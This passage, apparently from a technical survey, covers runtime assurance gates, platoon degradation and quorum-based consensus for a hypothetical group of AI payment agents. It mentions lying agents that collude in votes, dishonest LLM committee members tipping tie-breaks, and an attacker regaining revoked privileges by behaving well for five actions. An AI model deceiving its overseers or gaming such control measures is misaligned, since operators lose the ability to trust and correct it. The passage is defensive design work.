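| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −4.38 m | +0.35 m | 4.70 m |
| B | −40.50 m | +22.09 m | 25.43 m |
| C | −7.01 m | +0.78 m | 4.34 m |
| D | −202.50 m | +1.02 m | 4.69 m |

Settings C and D produced almost identical driving, but D's guarantee is practically worthless. A and C have better guarantees because they correct more strongly when the truck is close to the vehicle ahead. B kept a very large margin, but it doubled the normal 25-metre gap.

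Even A's guarantee doesn't rule out a collision. The required distance falls to 2 metres when both vehicles are stationary, so a truck that is 4.38 metres too close would have hit the one in front. The test runs stayed well within that bound, and they are better evidence for the design than the theorem is. The theorem also depends on the figure of 4.5 m/s², which Alan and colleagues chose by measuring the truck and adding a small margin. Worn brakes or a wet road could push the true value above that figure.

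### Platoons that widen their gaps

A radio link usually either works or doesn't, whereas a disturbance can vary continuously. Vehicle platoons show how a group can handle the loss of a link. Cars or trucks in a platoon drive close together to save fuel and road space, and share their speeds and braking by radio. Switching the system off at motorway speed would be dangerous, so it needs intermediate modes. Sljivo, Gallina and Kaiser arrange these modes in order in *Assuring Degradation Cascades of Car Platoons via Contracts*.

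| Mode | Source of information about other cars | Minimum gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platoon | Radio from the leader and from the car ahead | 20 m |
| Cooperative cruise control | Radio from the car ahead | 30 m |
| Adaptive cruise control | The car's own distance sensor | Larger, no figure given |
| Manual | The driver | Up to the driver |
| Standstill | None needed | Not applicable |

Each automated mode has its own contract. A car in platoon mode must recognise braking ahead within 30 milliseconds. The gap then stays above 20 metres, and never falls below 2 metres even if the car ahead brakes suddenly. If the car loses contact with the leader, it must change to cooperative cruise control within 10 milliseconds. In that mode it has 60 milliseconds to recognise braking and keeps a gap of 30 metres. The 2-metre minimum still holds, but the platoon uses more road space and fuel.

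Sljivo and colleagues checked these contracts by simulation and on model cars but did not formally prove them, and the simplified versions they publish show how easy it is to leave out an assumption. These versions assume that cars can brake at between 5 and 8 m/s² but don't mention speed. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower at 5 m/s², a 20-metre gap leaves the promised 2 metres only at speeds below about 77 km/h. Another contract switches a car from cooperative to adaptive cruise control when its distance sensor fails, even though adaptive cruise control relies on that sensor. This may be a slip, as their diagram requires a manual takeover when the sensor fails in adaptive mode, but designers have to avoid fallback levels that depend on the part that failed.

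A system can also change modes before it has the protection the new mode is meant to provide. A car can start using the 30-metre rule within 10 milliseconds, but if it slows by 2 metres per second relative to the car ahead, it needs 5 seconds to open the extra 10 metres. During those seconds it already reacts more slowly, as it does in the lower mode, but its gap is still shorter than that mode requires. Sljivo and colleagues treat this interval as a hazardous state in its own right, and want its frequency and length compared with acceptable hazard rates.

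Zarrouki, Klös and colleagues (2019), in *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons*, add finer steps for vehicles with no driver to take over. They calculate the gap between vehicles from the standstill distance, the reaction time and the speed.

gap = standstill distance + reaction time × speed

Every failure adds a fixed amount to the reaction time. Suppose the speed is 25 metres per second, the standstill distance 2 metres and the normal reaction time 0.4 seconds, which gives a gap of 12 metres. If a laser sensor fails and adds 0.1 seconds, the gap grows to 14.5 metres. If the radio link to the car ahead also fails, the car can ask the leader to forward the missing messages, and a forwarding delay of 0.2 seconds would increase the gap to 19.5 metres. When no acceptable substitute remains, the car leaves the platoon, pulls over as far as it can, stops and warns other drivers.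 When a fault clears, the car subtracts the time that fault added.

Adding up delays removes the need for a separate response to every combination of faults, but Zarrouki and colleagues make an exception for faults that interact. For example, a failed laser sensor adds a longer delay when the radio is also down, because the car then needs an exact distance rather than just enough information to tell whose messages it is receiving.

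Both platoon designs depend on detecting the fault. Zarrouki and colleagues assume a fast, reliable detector and leave its design to others. That assumption is reasonable for a failed radio link, but much less so for an agent that lies.

### Certificates and requirements that change while the system runs

The cars in a platoon may come from different manufacturers, so nobody can certify the whole combination in advance. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp proposed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for such systems. As Sljivo and colleagues describe them, engineers prepare several variants of a component's certificate during development. Each variant links a guarantee to the demands it makes on other components and to evidence available only at run time. When the components connect, they evaluate these conditions to determine which guarantees hold.

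For the payment group, one variant might permit any change if the database service guarantees a restore within ten minutes and a test restore succeeded that day. A weaker variant might permit only changes to settings and require just a saved copy of the old ones. If the test restore fails, the group drops to the weaker variant automatically. The method can only choose between variants that somebody wrote in advance, and its result is only as reliable as the evidence, so a component that misreports its backups would wrongly receive a certificate.

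*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) instead lets a program choose the weaker requirement. It uses signal temporal logic, which describes measured quantities over time. Unlike Tabuada and Neider's five-valued logic, this logic gives the amount by which a requirement holds or fails. If a thruster must always supply more than 100 newtons and its thrust drops from 110 to 80, the requirement fails by 20 newtons. A weaker requirement of 70 newtons would hold by 10.

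The designer sets an ideal requirement and a minimum acceptable one. When conditions get worse, a solver looks for the smallest weakening of the ideal requirement that would let the system satisfy it, along with the actions to do so. When conditions improve, the solver strengthens the requirement as far as possible. The designer doesn't have to write separate rules for degrading and recovering.

Chu and colleagues simulated an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline, with random thruster failures and murky water. The vehicle normally had 5 seconds to regain sight of the pipeline, and at most 15 seconds in poor visibility. Across 100 scenarios, it inspected an average of 86 metres of pipeline with their method, compared with 50 metres with an existing method that uses fixed responses. Results with their method varied more from run to run. The solver took 0.35 seconds longer per cycle on average,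 out of the 0.5 seconds available.

They warn against using the method for hard safety requirements such as collision avoidance, because those should not be negotiable. In the payment system, a solver could extend the deadline for deciding on changes from ten minutes to an hour, but it should not be able to relax the rule against conflicting changes.

### What carries over to software agents

Simplex suits language models in that it was designed for controllers nobody can verify. Bensalem and colleagues cite a safety benchmark on which none of sixteen popular agents scored above 60%. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that putting a gate and a certified fallback around such a component is attractive because the safety argument concerns only the gate, so engineers can replace the model without redoing the argument. It adds that nobody had precisely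 stated the conditions under which this works, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. A payment company that upgrades its agents every few months should therefore check that its safety argument carries over to new models before relying on it.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a gate of this kind for agents that issue refunds or change customers' accounts. A separate program checks each proposed action against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The result may depend on earlier actions, the state of the account and what the customer has already seen. If the gate rejects an action, the model can try again using the feedback, or Lean can repair the action. The proof covers only compliance with the written policy, so the gate will approve a bad refund if the policy permits it.

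Other projects borrow the structure of Simplex without its guarantee, as their papers acknowledge. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models' advice for industrial plants, separates the model's proposal from an independent evaluation but is not a certified protection system. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) is closer to the payment group because its agents vote on changes to cloud infrastructure. Its gate strictly enforces the voting procedure, but the vote provides only probabilistic assurance that a change is sensible.

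The deeper difficulty is again measuring distance, since a database migration has no obvious equivalent of the metres a car has to spare. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) is the most recent work to apply barrier functions to the text that language models generate. Any such method needs a function that scores how safe a text is, and its mathematical guarantee applies only to the score, so a text wrongly scored as safe can satisfy the guarantee and still be unsafe.

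Software also lacks inertia. The decision module can calculate its margin because a car can travel only so far in a tenth of a second, but a single software command can delete every customer record. Designers can partly make up for this by releasing changes gradually. For example, h could be €10,000 minus the value of the payments that a new version has charged and nobody has yet checked. If α is 0.1 per minute, the unchecked value may grow by up to €1,000 a minute at the start, but by only €200 a minute once it reaches €8,000. As staff or separate software confirm old payments, h rises and the release can speed up.

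This works only for harm that accumulates gradually and that the company can count, so it offers no protection against a change that exposes all the stored card numbers at once. The company also has to count the amounts actually charged, or a change that mishandles Japanese yen would look a hundred times less dangerous than it is.

### When there is no safe state to return to

Simplex also needs a baseline controller with a safe action available. Suppose an agent is sending 10,000 refunds to other banks and discovers after 4,000 that some of the amounts are wrong. Stopping would leave 6,000 customers without their refunds, continuing could lead to more mistakes, and the company cannot take back the first 4,000 by itself. Like a robot in the crowded flock, the agent has no permitted action left.

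*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains why software can look more reversible than it is. An agent can always return its context, the text it is working from, to an earlier point, but it may not be able to reverse its effects on the outside world. Some actions have no outside effects. Others have no exact inverse but allow an acceptable compensation, such as a corrective payment, and some can be neither reversed nor compensated for. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that even fewer systems could undo external effects such as payments.

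Restoring only the agent can make matters worse, because an agent restored to a checkpoint from before the 4,000 refunds has no record of sending them and may send them again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore describes a retry as safe only when there is evidence that the action never happened, that repeating it is harmless, or that the receiving system removes duplicates.

Compensating actions can serve as the baseline controller if they have been tested. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares such actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order after a failure. But a language model writes the recovery logic, so the fallback may share the weaknesses of the component it replaces. For the payment group, engineers should write and test the compensating actions in advance.

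The switch must also come earlier than it would in a car. Recovery is possible only before the first irreversible step, so the gate has to check the whole batch of refunds just before that step, including whether a tested compensation exists for each kind of error. Agents can complete all reversible preparation before this check. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving a snapshot before destructive actions and requiring human approval for irreversible external ones, because snapshots cannot undo those.

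Returning to normal operation needs as much care. In *SafeHarness* (2026), an agent loses privileges one step at a time after confirmed attacks, and regains a step after a run of safe actions, for example five. This keeps one incident from disabling the agent permanently, but an attacker can regain privileges by behaving well for five actions. Mehmood and colleagues instead restore the advanced controller when a calculation shows that the next few steps are safe even if every agent acts in the worst possible way. A group of language-model agents can rarely calculate that. It would be safer for the payment group to regain a level only after the operator has found the cause of the fault and replaced the agent responsible.

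## How does quorum size affect safety and availability?

Every assurance level in the payment group depends on a vote, and the quorum is the easiest part of the vote to change. A larger quorum makes it harder for lying agents to get conflicting changes approved, but it also lets fewer silent agents block all decisions.

### The overlap rule

If n agents vote and each decision needs q endorsements, two conflicting decisions need 2q endorsements between them. There are only n agents, so at least 2q − n of them must have endorsed both.

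shared members ≥ 2q − n

Honest agents never endorse two conflicting versions, so with a quorum of q out of n agents, a conflict requires at least 2q − n Byzantine agents. For a quorum of five out of seven, that is three. The group also needs q agents to answer, so it stalls if more than n − q are silent.

Raising the quorum by one means that causing a conflict takes two more liars, but the group can tolerate one fewer silent agent. With a quorum of six out of seven, a conflict takes five liars, but two silent agents can block every decision. With a bare majority of four out of seven, one liar is enough to cause a conflict. Protocols that rely on bare majorities, such as the widely used Raft, are designed for machines that may crash but never lie.

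### From a fault limit to a probability

The overlap rule gives the number of faults that would break a guarantee, but not how likely that many faults are. Frank and colleagues argue that designers should calculate this probability. Every machine can fail, so the number of faults can always exceed the limit, and no protocol is certain to be safe. Storage companies already express reliability as a probability. Amazon, for example, describes the durability of its S3 service as 99.999999999%.

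A fault limit also doesn't account for differences between machines or between times of day. In a talk on the paper, Frank and colleagues cite figures for cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice. The provider took back fewer than 5% of them between 4 p.m. and 4 a.m., but 60% between 4 a.m. and noon.

They list every combination of working and faulty machines, identify those the protocol can handle, and add up their probabilities. A combination counts as safe only if the working machines agree whatever order their messages arrive in, so the total is the probability that the guarantee holds.

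Each of three machines running Raft can be working or faulty, which gives eight combinations. Raft needs at least two working machines, so it can handle the combination with no faults and the three with one fault. If each machine independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the probability that one of these four combinations occurs is 99.97%.

0.99³ + 3 × 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.999702

The remaining 0.03% consists of stalls, because crashes alone cannot make Raft commit conflicting decisions under the conditions that Frank and colleagues derive. Nine machines with an 8% fault rate also reach 99.97%. If each of them costs a tenth as much, the larger cluster costs less than a third as much as the smaller one.

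The results are more surprising for PBFT, which tolerates nodes that send false messages. The table applies the same method to four group sizes, again with a 1% fault rate.

| Agents | Quorum | Safety guarantee lost, per million | Liveness guarantee lost, per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 592 | 592 |
| 5 | 4 | 9.9 | 980 |
| 7 | 5 | 34 | 34 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.68 | 54 |

Adding a fifth agent to a group of four makes safety failures about 60 times rarer, even though both groups tolerate one fault by the usual count. The quorum grows from three agents to four, so any two quorums share at least three members instead of two. Liveness failures become about 1.67 times as common, by Frank and colleagues' rounded figures. The group of five is even safer than the group of seven, which has the same overlap of three but more agents that could be faulty.

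These figures assume that faults are independent, that each machine's fault rate is constant and that nobody replaces machines. Frank and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and note that real faults cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities. The PBFT figures also count every fault as Byzantine, which is pessimistic for ordinary servers. Frank and colleagues cite a rate of about 0.01% at Google for processors that silently miscalculate, compared with an annual rate of 4% for ordinary server faults.

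### Five or six endorsements out of seven

Suppose each of the seven payment agents is faulty 1% of the time, independently of the others. With a quorum of five, the safety guarantee fails when three or more are faulty. There are 35 ways to choose three agents from seven, and the cases with more than three faults add very little to the probability of failure.

Pr(3 or more faulty) = 35 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴ + 35 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99³ + … ≈ 0.000034

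That probability is 3.4 in 100,000. With a quorum of six, the safety guarantee fails only when five or more agents are faulty, which has a probability of about 2 in a billion.

Pr(5 or more faulty) = 21 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99² + … ≈ 0.0000000021

But two faulty agents are now enough to stall the group.

Pr(2 or more faulty) = 21 × 0.01² × 0.99⁵ + 35 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴ + … ≈ 0.0020

Liveness therefore falls from 99.997% to about 99.8%. With a quorum of five, the group loses its safety and liveness guarantees at the same time, for about 18 minutes a year. A quorum of six cuts the time without the safety guarantee to less than a tenth of a second a year but raises the time without the liveness guarantee to nearly 18 hours.

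| Quorum out of 7 | Liars needed for a conflict | Silent agents needed for a stall | Safety guarantee lost, per million | Liveness guarantee lost, per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 67,935 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 34 | 34 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.002 | 2,031 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.00000001 | 67,935 |

Eighteen hours of stalled votes is a minor problem for a company that can keep using yesterday's configuration in the meantime. At a 1% fault rate, raising the quorum from five to six is worthwhile if losing safety is more than about 59 times as bad as a stall. This threshold falls as the fault rate rises, from about 600 times at 0.1% to only 5 times at 10%.

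An error in the estimated fault rate can matter more than the choice of quorum. With a quorum of five, the probability of losing safety grows roughly with the cube of the fault rate. At a 10% fault rate, this probability is 2.6%, about 750 times higher than at 1%. A quorum of six would reduce it to 0.018% at the same 10% fault rate, but the group would be stalled 15% of the time. If the total fault rate is 1% and only one fault in ten is Byzantine, the probability of losing safety with a quorum of five is about 3.5 in 100 million, and a quorum of six adds little practical benefit.

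The figure of 2 in a billion is the most doubtful. If a single shared cause made five agents lie together once in a million, it would raise that figure about 500-fold, and agents built on one model have many possible shared causes. Adding an eighth agent might be better than requiring a larger quorum of the original seven. A quorum of six out of eight would lose safety one-fiftieth as often as five out of seven and stall only 1.6 times as often, but only if the new agent's faults are independent of the others'.

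### Separate quorums for separate phases

Consensus protocols usually work in phases, and different phases can use different quorums. In Paxos, a classic protocol for machines that may crash but never send false messages, a new leader first collects the earlier decisions stored by a quorum of machines. It then stores each new decision on a quorum. Designers long required all quorums to overlap, even those from the same phase. *Flexible Paxos* (Howard, Malkhi and Spiegelman, 2016) proved that only quorums from different phases need to overlap.

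leader-change quorum + storage quorum > n

Two storage quorums can have no machines in common, because a single leader coordinates both. When that leader is replaced, earlier decisions are at risk unless the new leader gets a reply from at least one machine that stored each of them. The overlap between quorums from different phases ensures that it does.

With ten machines, the leader can store each decision on only three, as long as a new leader gets replies from eight. Leaders rarely change, so most operations become faster. In a test with eight machines, reducing the storage quorum to four cut the average delay from 42 to 37 milliseconds and raised throughput from 198 to 264 requests per second, although part of the gain came from sending fewer messages.

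The arrangement also creates an intermediate state between working and stopped. With the usual majority quorum of six, ten machines stop making decisions at the fifth crash. With a quorum of three for storing decisions and eight for electing a leader, the third crash leaves the group unable to replace its leader, but the current leader can continue through seven crashes of other machines. In this state, an operator could be told that the group is working normally but would stop making decisions if its leader failed. *Relaxed Paxos* (Howard and Mortier, 2022) weakens the overlap requirement further. Once a new leader learns of a value proposed in an earlier round, its quorum no longer needs to overlap with the storage quorums of that round or any before it.

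When agents may lie, quorums must share more than one member. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) extends the idea of overlapping quorums by letting the agents run the protocol with one quorum while each client chooses how many votes to require before it treats a decision as final. If the payment agents use a quorum of five and the software that releases changes waits for six votes, the two quorums share at least four members.

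6 + 5 − 7 = 4

A conflict with a released change then requires four lying voters, or five if the software waits for all seven votes. The software can wait for more votes on one change without doing so for others.

Their analysis also distinguishes between lying agents that want to stop the system and those that want to keep it running. A bribed agent may try to get a payment made twice but otherwise vote normally, because it earns fees while the service runs. If the agents use a quorum of 70% and the client waits for 80%, the protocol can tolerate 20% ordinary Byzantine agents plus just under 30% bribed agents. This total exceeds the usual limit of one third only because the bribed agents help the group reach decisions, so the system loses liveness if the designer is wrong about their motives.

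### Quorums that only probably overlap

Large groups can use much smaller quorums if they accept a small chance that two quorums share no members. Malkhi, Reiter and Wright introduced this approach in *Probabilistic Quorum Systems* in 1997. Each operation picks a random quorum of l√n of the n servers, where the designer chooses l. The probability that two such quorums share no members is at most e^(−l²).

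With 100 servers and l = 2, each quorum has 20 members, so a randomly chosen server has an 80% chance of being outside the first operation's quorum. If the second operation chose its 20 servers independently, with repeats allowed, the probability that all of them were outside the first quorum would be 0.8²⁰, or 1.15%. The actual probability is lower because the second operation chooses 20 different servers.

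exact probability = 0.66%; upper bound = e⁻⁴ = 1.8%

Raising l to 3 gives quorums of 30 and a bound of about 0.012%. A system that required a strict majority would need quorums of 51 servers and would stop after 50 crashes, whereas the system with quorums of 20 can continue through 80.

Frank and colleagues extend the same reasoning to lost data. Suppose a cluster of 100 machines stores each decision on ten of them, and each machine has a 10% chance of failing. There is roughly a 50% chance that ten or more machines fail, which a strict fault limit would treat as a breach. But a decision is lost only if all ten machines storing it fail, and the chance of that is one in ten billion.

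The main condition is that programs choose quorums at random. If they always use the nearest servers, or a liar chooses the quorum, two quorums may fail to overlap far more often than the formula predicts. Malkhi and colleagues also limit the method to systems where an inconsistency is harmful but recoverable. They suggest combining random quorums with strict ones, so that operations on strict quorums remain consistent with each other.

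*QScale* (2025) builds a full consensus protocol on small random quorums and evaluates it with 1,000 machines and quorums of about 63 to 158. Random quorums are useless for seven agents, though, because two random quorums of three have no member in common 11% of the time, and any two quorums of four or more overlap however they are chosen. A payment company with hundreds of monitoring agents could use small random quorums to read the status of a change, but it should keep strict quorums for approving one.

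### Tuning the quorum to stakes and honest mistakes

The calculations so far assume that working agents always endorse a good change. Language models often disagree about good changes, so a larger quorum blocks more of them than expected from the fault rate alone. Quorum size also affects how many bad changes pass.

Suppose one in ten proposed changes is bad, each agent endorses 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, and the agents judge independently. For each quorum, the last column shows how many times worse approving a bad change must be than rejecting a good one for that quorum to be the best choice.

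| Quorum out of 7 | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | Best range of relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 99.7% | 3.3% | Below 7 |
| 5 | 97.4% | 0.47% | 7 to 260 |
| 6 | 85.0% | 0.037% | 260 to 9,300 |
| 7 | 47.8% | 0.001% | Above 9,300 |

Raising the quorum from five to six now blocks an extra 12% of good changes, far more than the 0.2% stalled by faults. *TRUST* (2026), a framework for panels of AI auditors, gives a formula that combines both causes. With a quorum of five, a 1% chance that each agent is malicious lowers the approval rate for good changes from 97.4% to 96.8%. A quorum of four (the first row) is an option only if no agent lies, because two such quorums may share only one agent.

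Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion about animal and human groups in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches 100% if the quorum, as a share of the group, lies between the rate at which individuals wrongly say yes and the rate at which they rightly say yes. A simple majority often lies outside that range. In one of their simulations, wrongly saying yes was ten times as harmful as wrongly saying no, so individuals were already reluctant to say yes. Majority voting made large groups less accurate than individuals, while a quorum of 3.5% made them almost always right.

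If engineers tell each agent to endorse a change only when almost certain it is good, and also raise the quorum because mistakes are harmful, they count that harm twice. The payment group can't offset its agents' caution with a tiny quorum, because its quorums need to overlap. Its agents should therefore endorse any change they think is probably good, and the quorum should provide the extra caution.

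Instead of a fixed quorum, a system can require the winning answer to lead the next most popular one by a set number of votes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) samples a language model repeatedly until one answer leads by k votes. With two possible answers and independent samples that are right 90% of the time, the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + 9ᵏ), or one in 730 when k is 3. The lead needed for a given overall success rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs a lead about three votes larger.

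Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that two dishonest members in a committee of ten language models could turn a 5–3 split among the honest members into a tie, which the protocol's tie-break rule then settled in the dishonest members' favour. Requiring a lead of at least one vote eliminated invalid decisions in their tests. It also reduced the share of tasks that reached a decision, but by no more than two percentage points.

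Stakes can also change an attacker's behaviour. Malkhi, Nayak and Ren suggest that a client require more votes for a $1 million transaction than for a $5 one, because more agents may be willing to collude for the larger sum. They also suggest requiring more votes after seeing votes for conflicting values, a possible sign of an attack. Together with the calculations above, this gives the payment group some workable rules:

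- Changes that the operator can reverse within minutes need five endorsements.
- Irreversible changes, and those affecting large sums, need six and wait if two agents are silent.
- If the estimated fault rate rises well above 1%, every change needs six.
- If the estimate approaches 10%, the group stops approving changes by itself, because it would be stalled 15% of the time anyway and the estimate is probably unreliable.

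These rules amount to a crude way of giving each decision its own level of assurance.

### Why the quorum should not fall when agents fail

If three of the seven agents stop answering while an urgent change awaits approval, the remaining four cannot form a quorum of five. Lowering the quorum to four would let them approve the change, but the silent agents may be running normally behind a broken network link. If one of the four is a liar, it could vote with both groups, so that the four approve one version of the change while the other three, with the liar's vote, approve another. With a quorum of three, the two groups could approve conflicting versions even without a liar.

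The blockchain Ethereum has a mechanism that carries this risk. Its participants, called validators, vote in proportion to the money they have deposited, and a block becomes final only with more than two thirds of the total vote. If no block becomes final for four rounds, about 26 minutes, the protocol begins shrinking the deposits of validators that appear inactive and continues until the active ones hold two thirds of the total. Ethereum first used this mechanism in May 2023.

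*Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2024) analyses what happens if a network failure splits honest validators into two groups. Each group sees the other as inactive and reduces the other's weight. After about three weeks, the two groups can finalise conflicting blocks even if every validator is honest. Byzantine validators can shorten that time. Pavloff and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely because the split would have to last so long. This slowness makes the mechanism tolerable, but a payment group that lowered its quorum within minutes would not have that protection.

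Failures also change what the operator should believe about the remaining agents. At an independent fault rate of 1%, exactly three of seven agents fail about 34 times in a million. Suppose the operator initially saw a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unusual condition in which each agent fails 30% of the time. Three failures raise the probability of that condition to 87%. The remaining four agents now deserve less trust, which is a reason to raise the quorum.

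Raising the quorum size during an incident is difficult because some programs may still use the old size. *Dynamic Byzantine Quorum Systems* (Alvisi, Malkhi and colleagues, 2000) describes nine storage servers with quorums of six. Any two quorums share at least three servers, so if one server returns false data, the correct responses still outnumber the false one. To tolerate two such servers, the system can switch to quorums of seven, which share at least five. But a program that hasn't received notice of the switch still reads from six servers, which may share only four with a new quorum. If two of those four return false data, there can be as many false responses as correct ones. Alvisi and colleagues solve this by sending notice of each switch to a larger set of servers, but a system that adjusts between tolerating one and two faulty servers then needs 11 servers instead of nine.

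In *Threat Adaptive Byzantine Fault Tolerant State-Machine Replication*, by Simões Silva, Graczyk and colleagues, agents vote in calm conditions to adopt a faster, less resilient configuration, and at the same time agree on the stricter one they will return to. A separate threat detector later triggers the return, so the agents don't have to vote in the middle of an attack. The design relies on the detector warning early enough and on the network delivering messages on time.

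The payment group could likewise raise its quorum automatically on a warning but lower it only with the operator's approval. If three agents stay silent, the operator should revoke their signing keys and add replacements. Until the replacements arrive, the four remaining agents could vote as a new group with a quorum of three, since the revoked agents can no longer endorse anything. However, at a 1% fault rate, this smaller group loses its safety guarantee about 17 times as often as the original seven, so it should have a lower assurance level and a shorter list of permitted changes.

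## Can each group decision carry its own level of assurance?

A quorum rule makes no distinction between decisions that meet the quorum. If the payment group's quorum is five, a change with five endorsements and one with seven both count as approved, although undoing the second would take two more liars. Several consensus protocols attach a level of assurance to each decision, expressed as a probability, a grade, or the number of liars the decision can withstand.

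### Two kinds of probabilistic consensus

The term "probabilistic consensus" covers two kinds of protocol. In the first, honest agents never reach conflicting decisions, but the time they need to decide is random. In the second, they have a small chance of reaching conflicting decisions.

The first kind dates from 1983, when Michael Ben-Or and Michael Rabin published protocols in which agents toss coins. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had proved that no protocol without randomness can always be safe and always finish if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one agent may crash. Tossing coins avoids this limit. In each round, the agents exchange their current choices. An agent that sees enough support for one choice decides on it, and if there is no clear result, the agents toss coins to pick their choices for the next round.

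If five honest agents each flip their own coin, all five get the same result one time in 16, so there is a 0.16% chance that they still haven't matched after 100 rounds. Rabin's agents share one coin. If some agents already hold a choice and the others follow the coin, the coin matches that choice half the time, and the chance of no match falls to 0.1% after ten rounds. Mismatches can delay the decision, but they never cause agents to make conflicting decisions.

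*Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues, 2025) presents protocols of both kinds for a network that, at each step, picks a sender and a receiver at random and delivers the oldest message waiting between them. A liar therefore gains no influence by flooding the network. With seven agents, the first protocol tolerates two liars, is always safe, and finishes with probability one. The second tolerates three liars and always finishes, but is safe only with high probability.

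In the second protocol, the agents forward signed proposals to each other in four phases, and each agent then picks the value that appears most often among those it has accepted. This is safe if every honest agent hears from every other honest agent in each phase. If all links are equally likely to deliver the next message, the formula that Danezis and colleagues derive gives this bound for seven agents, where R is the number of rounds per phase:

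chance of failure in one phase ≤ 42 × e^(−4R/49)

Over all four phases, the bound is 4.8% with 100 rounds per phase and 0.0014% with 200.

They also prove that no protocol in this setting can be both safe with probability one and certain to finish if even one agent may crash, so the designer must choose which guarantee to weaken. The payment group should weaken the deadline when it approves changes, since a late approval usually does little harm. The second kind of protocol, which keeps the deadline and weakens safety, suits decisions that are worthless after a deadline, such as whether to block a suspicious transfer before the bank sends it. However, an attacker who can split the network may make each half decide differently. Danezis and colleagues present random delivery as a useful abstraction and do not argue that it describes real networks more accurately.

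### How waiting makes a payment safer

Bitcoin is the best-known system whose safety is probabilistic. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008) describes a design in which computers called miners compete to add blocks of payments to a chain. Each miner's chance of adding the next block is proportional to its computing power, and participants accept the longest chain. An attacker can take back a payment by secretly building a longer chain that contains a different version of the payment. To guard against this, the recipient waits until miners have added several more blocks, called confirmations.

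The probability that an attacker who is z blocks behind ever catches up is (q/p)ᶻ, where q is the attacker's share of the computing power, p is the honest miners' remaining share, and q is smaller than p. For an attacker with 10% of the power who is six blocks behind, this is about two in a million.

(0.1/0.9)⁶ ≈ 0.0000019

But the attacker has also been mining while the recipient waited, and may be fewer than six blocks behind. Allowing for this, Nakamoto calculated that the attack succeeds with probability 0.00024. *Double Spend Races* (Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, 2017) corrected the figure to 0.00059. Nakamoto had assumed that honest miners take exactly the average time to find their blocks, but when they take longer, the attacker has more time to catch up.

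| Attacker's share of computing power | Confirmations for a risk below 0.1% (Nakamoto) | Corrected number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 | 6 |
| 20% | 11 | 13 |
| 30% | 24 | 32 |
| 45% | 340 | 539 |

Confirmations are easy to count, but the assurance they provide depends on the attacker's share of the computing power, which nobody can observe directly. Six confirmations leave a 0.06% risk if the attacker has 10% of the power and a 16% risk if the attacker has 30%. An attacker with half the power or more always catches up eventually.

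The recipient can also use the time the blocks took to estimate the risk. Against a 10% attacker, honest miners need an average of 67 minutes for six blocks. By Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formula, a payment with six confirmations carries a risk of 0.024% if the blocks took exactly that long, but 0.42%, about 17 times as much, if they took twice as long.

Waiting increases assurance in Bitcoin because honest miners keep adding work that the attacker has to match. An approved change in the payment group gains no assurance from an hour in a queue unless the agents use that hour to add support for it.

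### Repeated random polls

Team Rocket, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Probabilistic Leaderless BFT Consensus through Metastability*, introduced the Snow family of protocols, in which participants repeatedly poll small random samples of each other. The Avalanche blockchains use a member of this family. Buchwald, Buttolph and colleagues (2025), in *Snowman for partial synchrony*, describe a simple version for choosing between two values, red and blue. In each round, every participant follows these steps:

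1. It asks 80 randomly chosen participants for their current colour.
2. If at least 41 report the other colour, it switches to that colour.
3. If at least 72 report its current colour, it adds one to a counter. Otherwise it resets the counter to zero.
4. When the counter reaches 12, it decides on its current colour.

If at most 75% of the honest participants are red and every Byzantine participant pretends to be red, the chance that a poll finds 72 or more red participants is below 1.31%, and the chance of twelve such polls in a row is below 1 in 10²². Once at least 75% of the honest participants are red, they almost certainly stay that way. Buchwald and colleagues bound the chance of conflicting decisions at 3 in 10 million for up to 10,000 participants, each polling five times a second for 1,000 years.

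The counter is a running measure of assurance, so an application could accept small payments after a shorter streak. *Frosty* (2024) notes that the stopping rule is easy to adapt so that participants decide sooner when most of them are correct. A streak of three has a probability of about two in a million when at most 75% of honest participants are red. The chance that the group will later choose blue is a different figure, because it also depends on how often the group is this divided and how many polls take place. Snowball, a related protocol, attaches a level called "confidence" to each participant's value. *An Analysis of Avalanche Consensus* (2024) explains that this level affects whether the participant switches to another value, so it shouldn't be read as a probability either.

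These bounds assume that messages arrive within a known time and that participants poll in step. Buchwald and colleagues also present a version that needs neither assumption. In this version, a participant that finds 72 reds locks on red, then switches to blue only if 72 participants in one sample report having been locked on blue for long enough. This version's bound is 2 in 100,000, about 67 times looser.

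Liveness is more fragile, because an attacker who controls more than roughly the square root of the number of participants can slow decisions down. *Frosty* adds a fallback to ordinary quorum voting for that case. The proofs also require at least 250 participants, with fewer than a fifth Byzantine. The payment group would need a different method, since two liars among its seven agents make up 29%.

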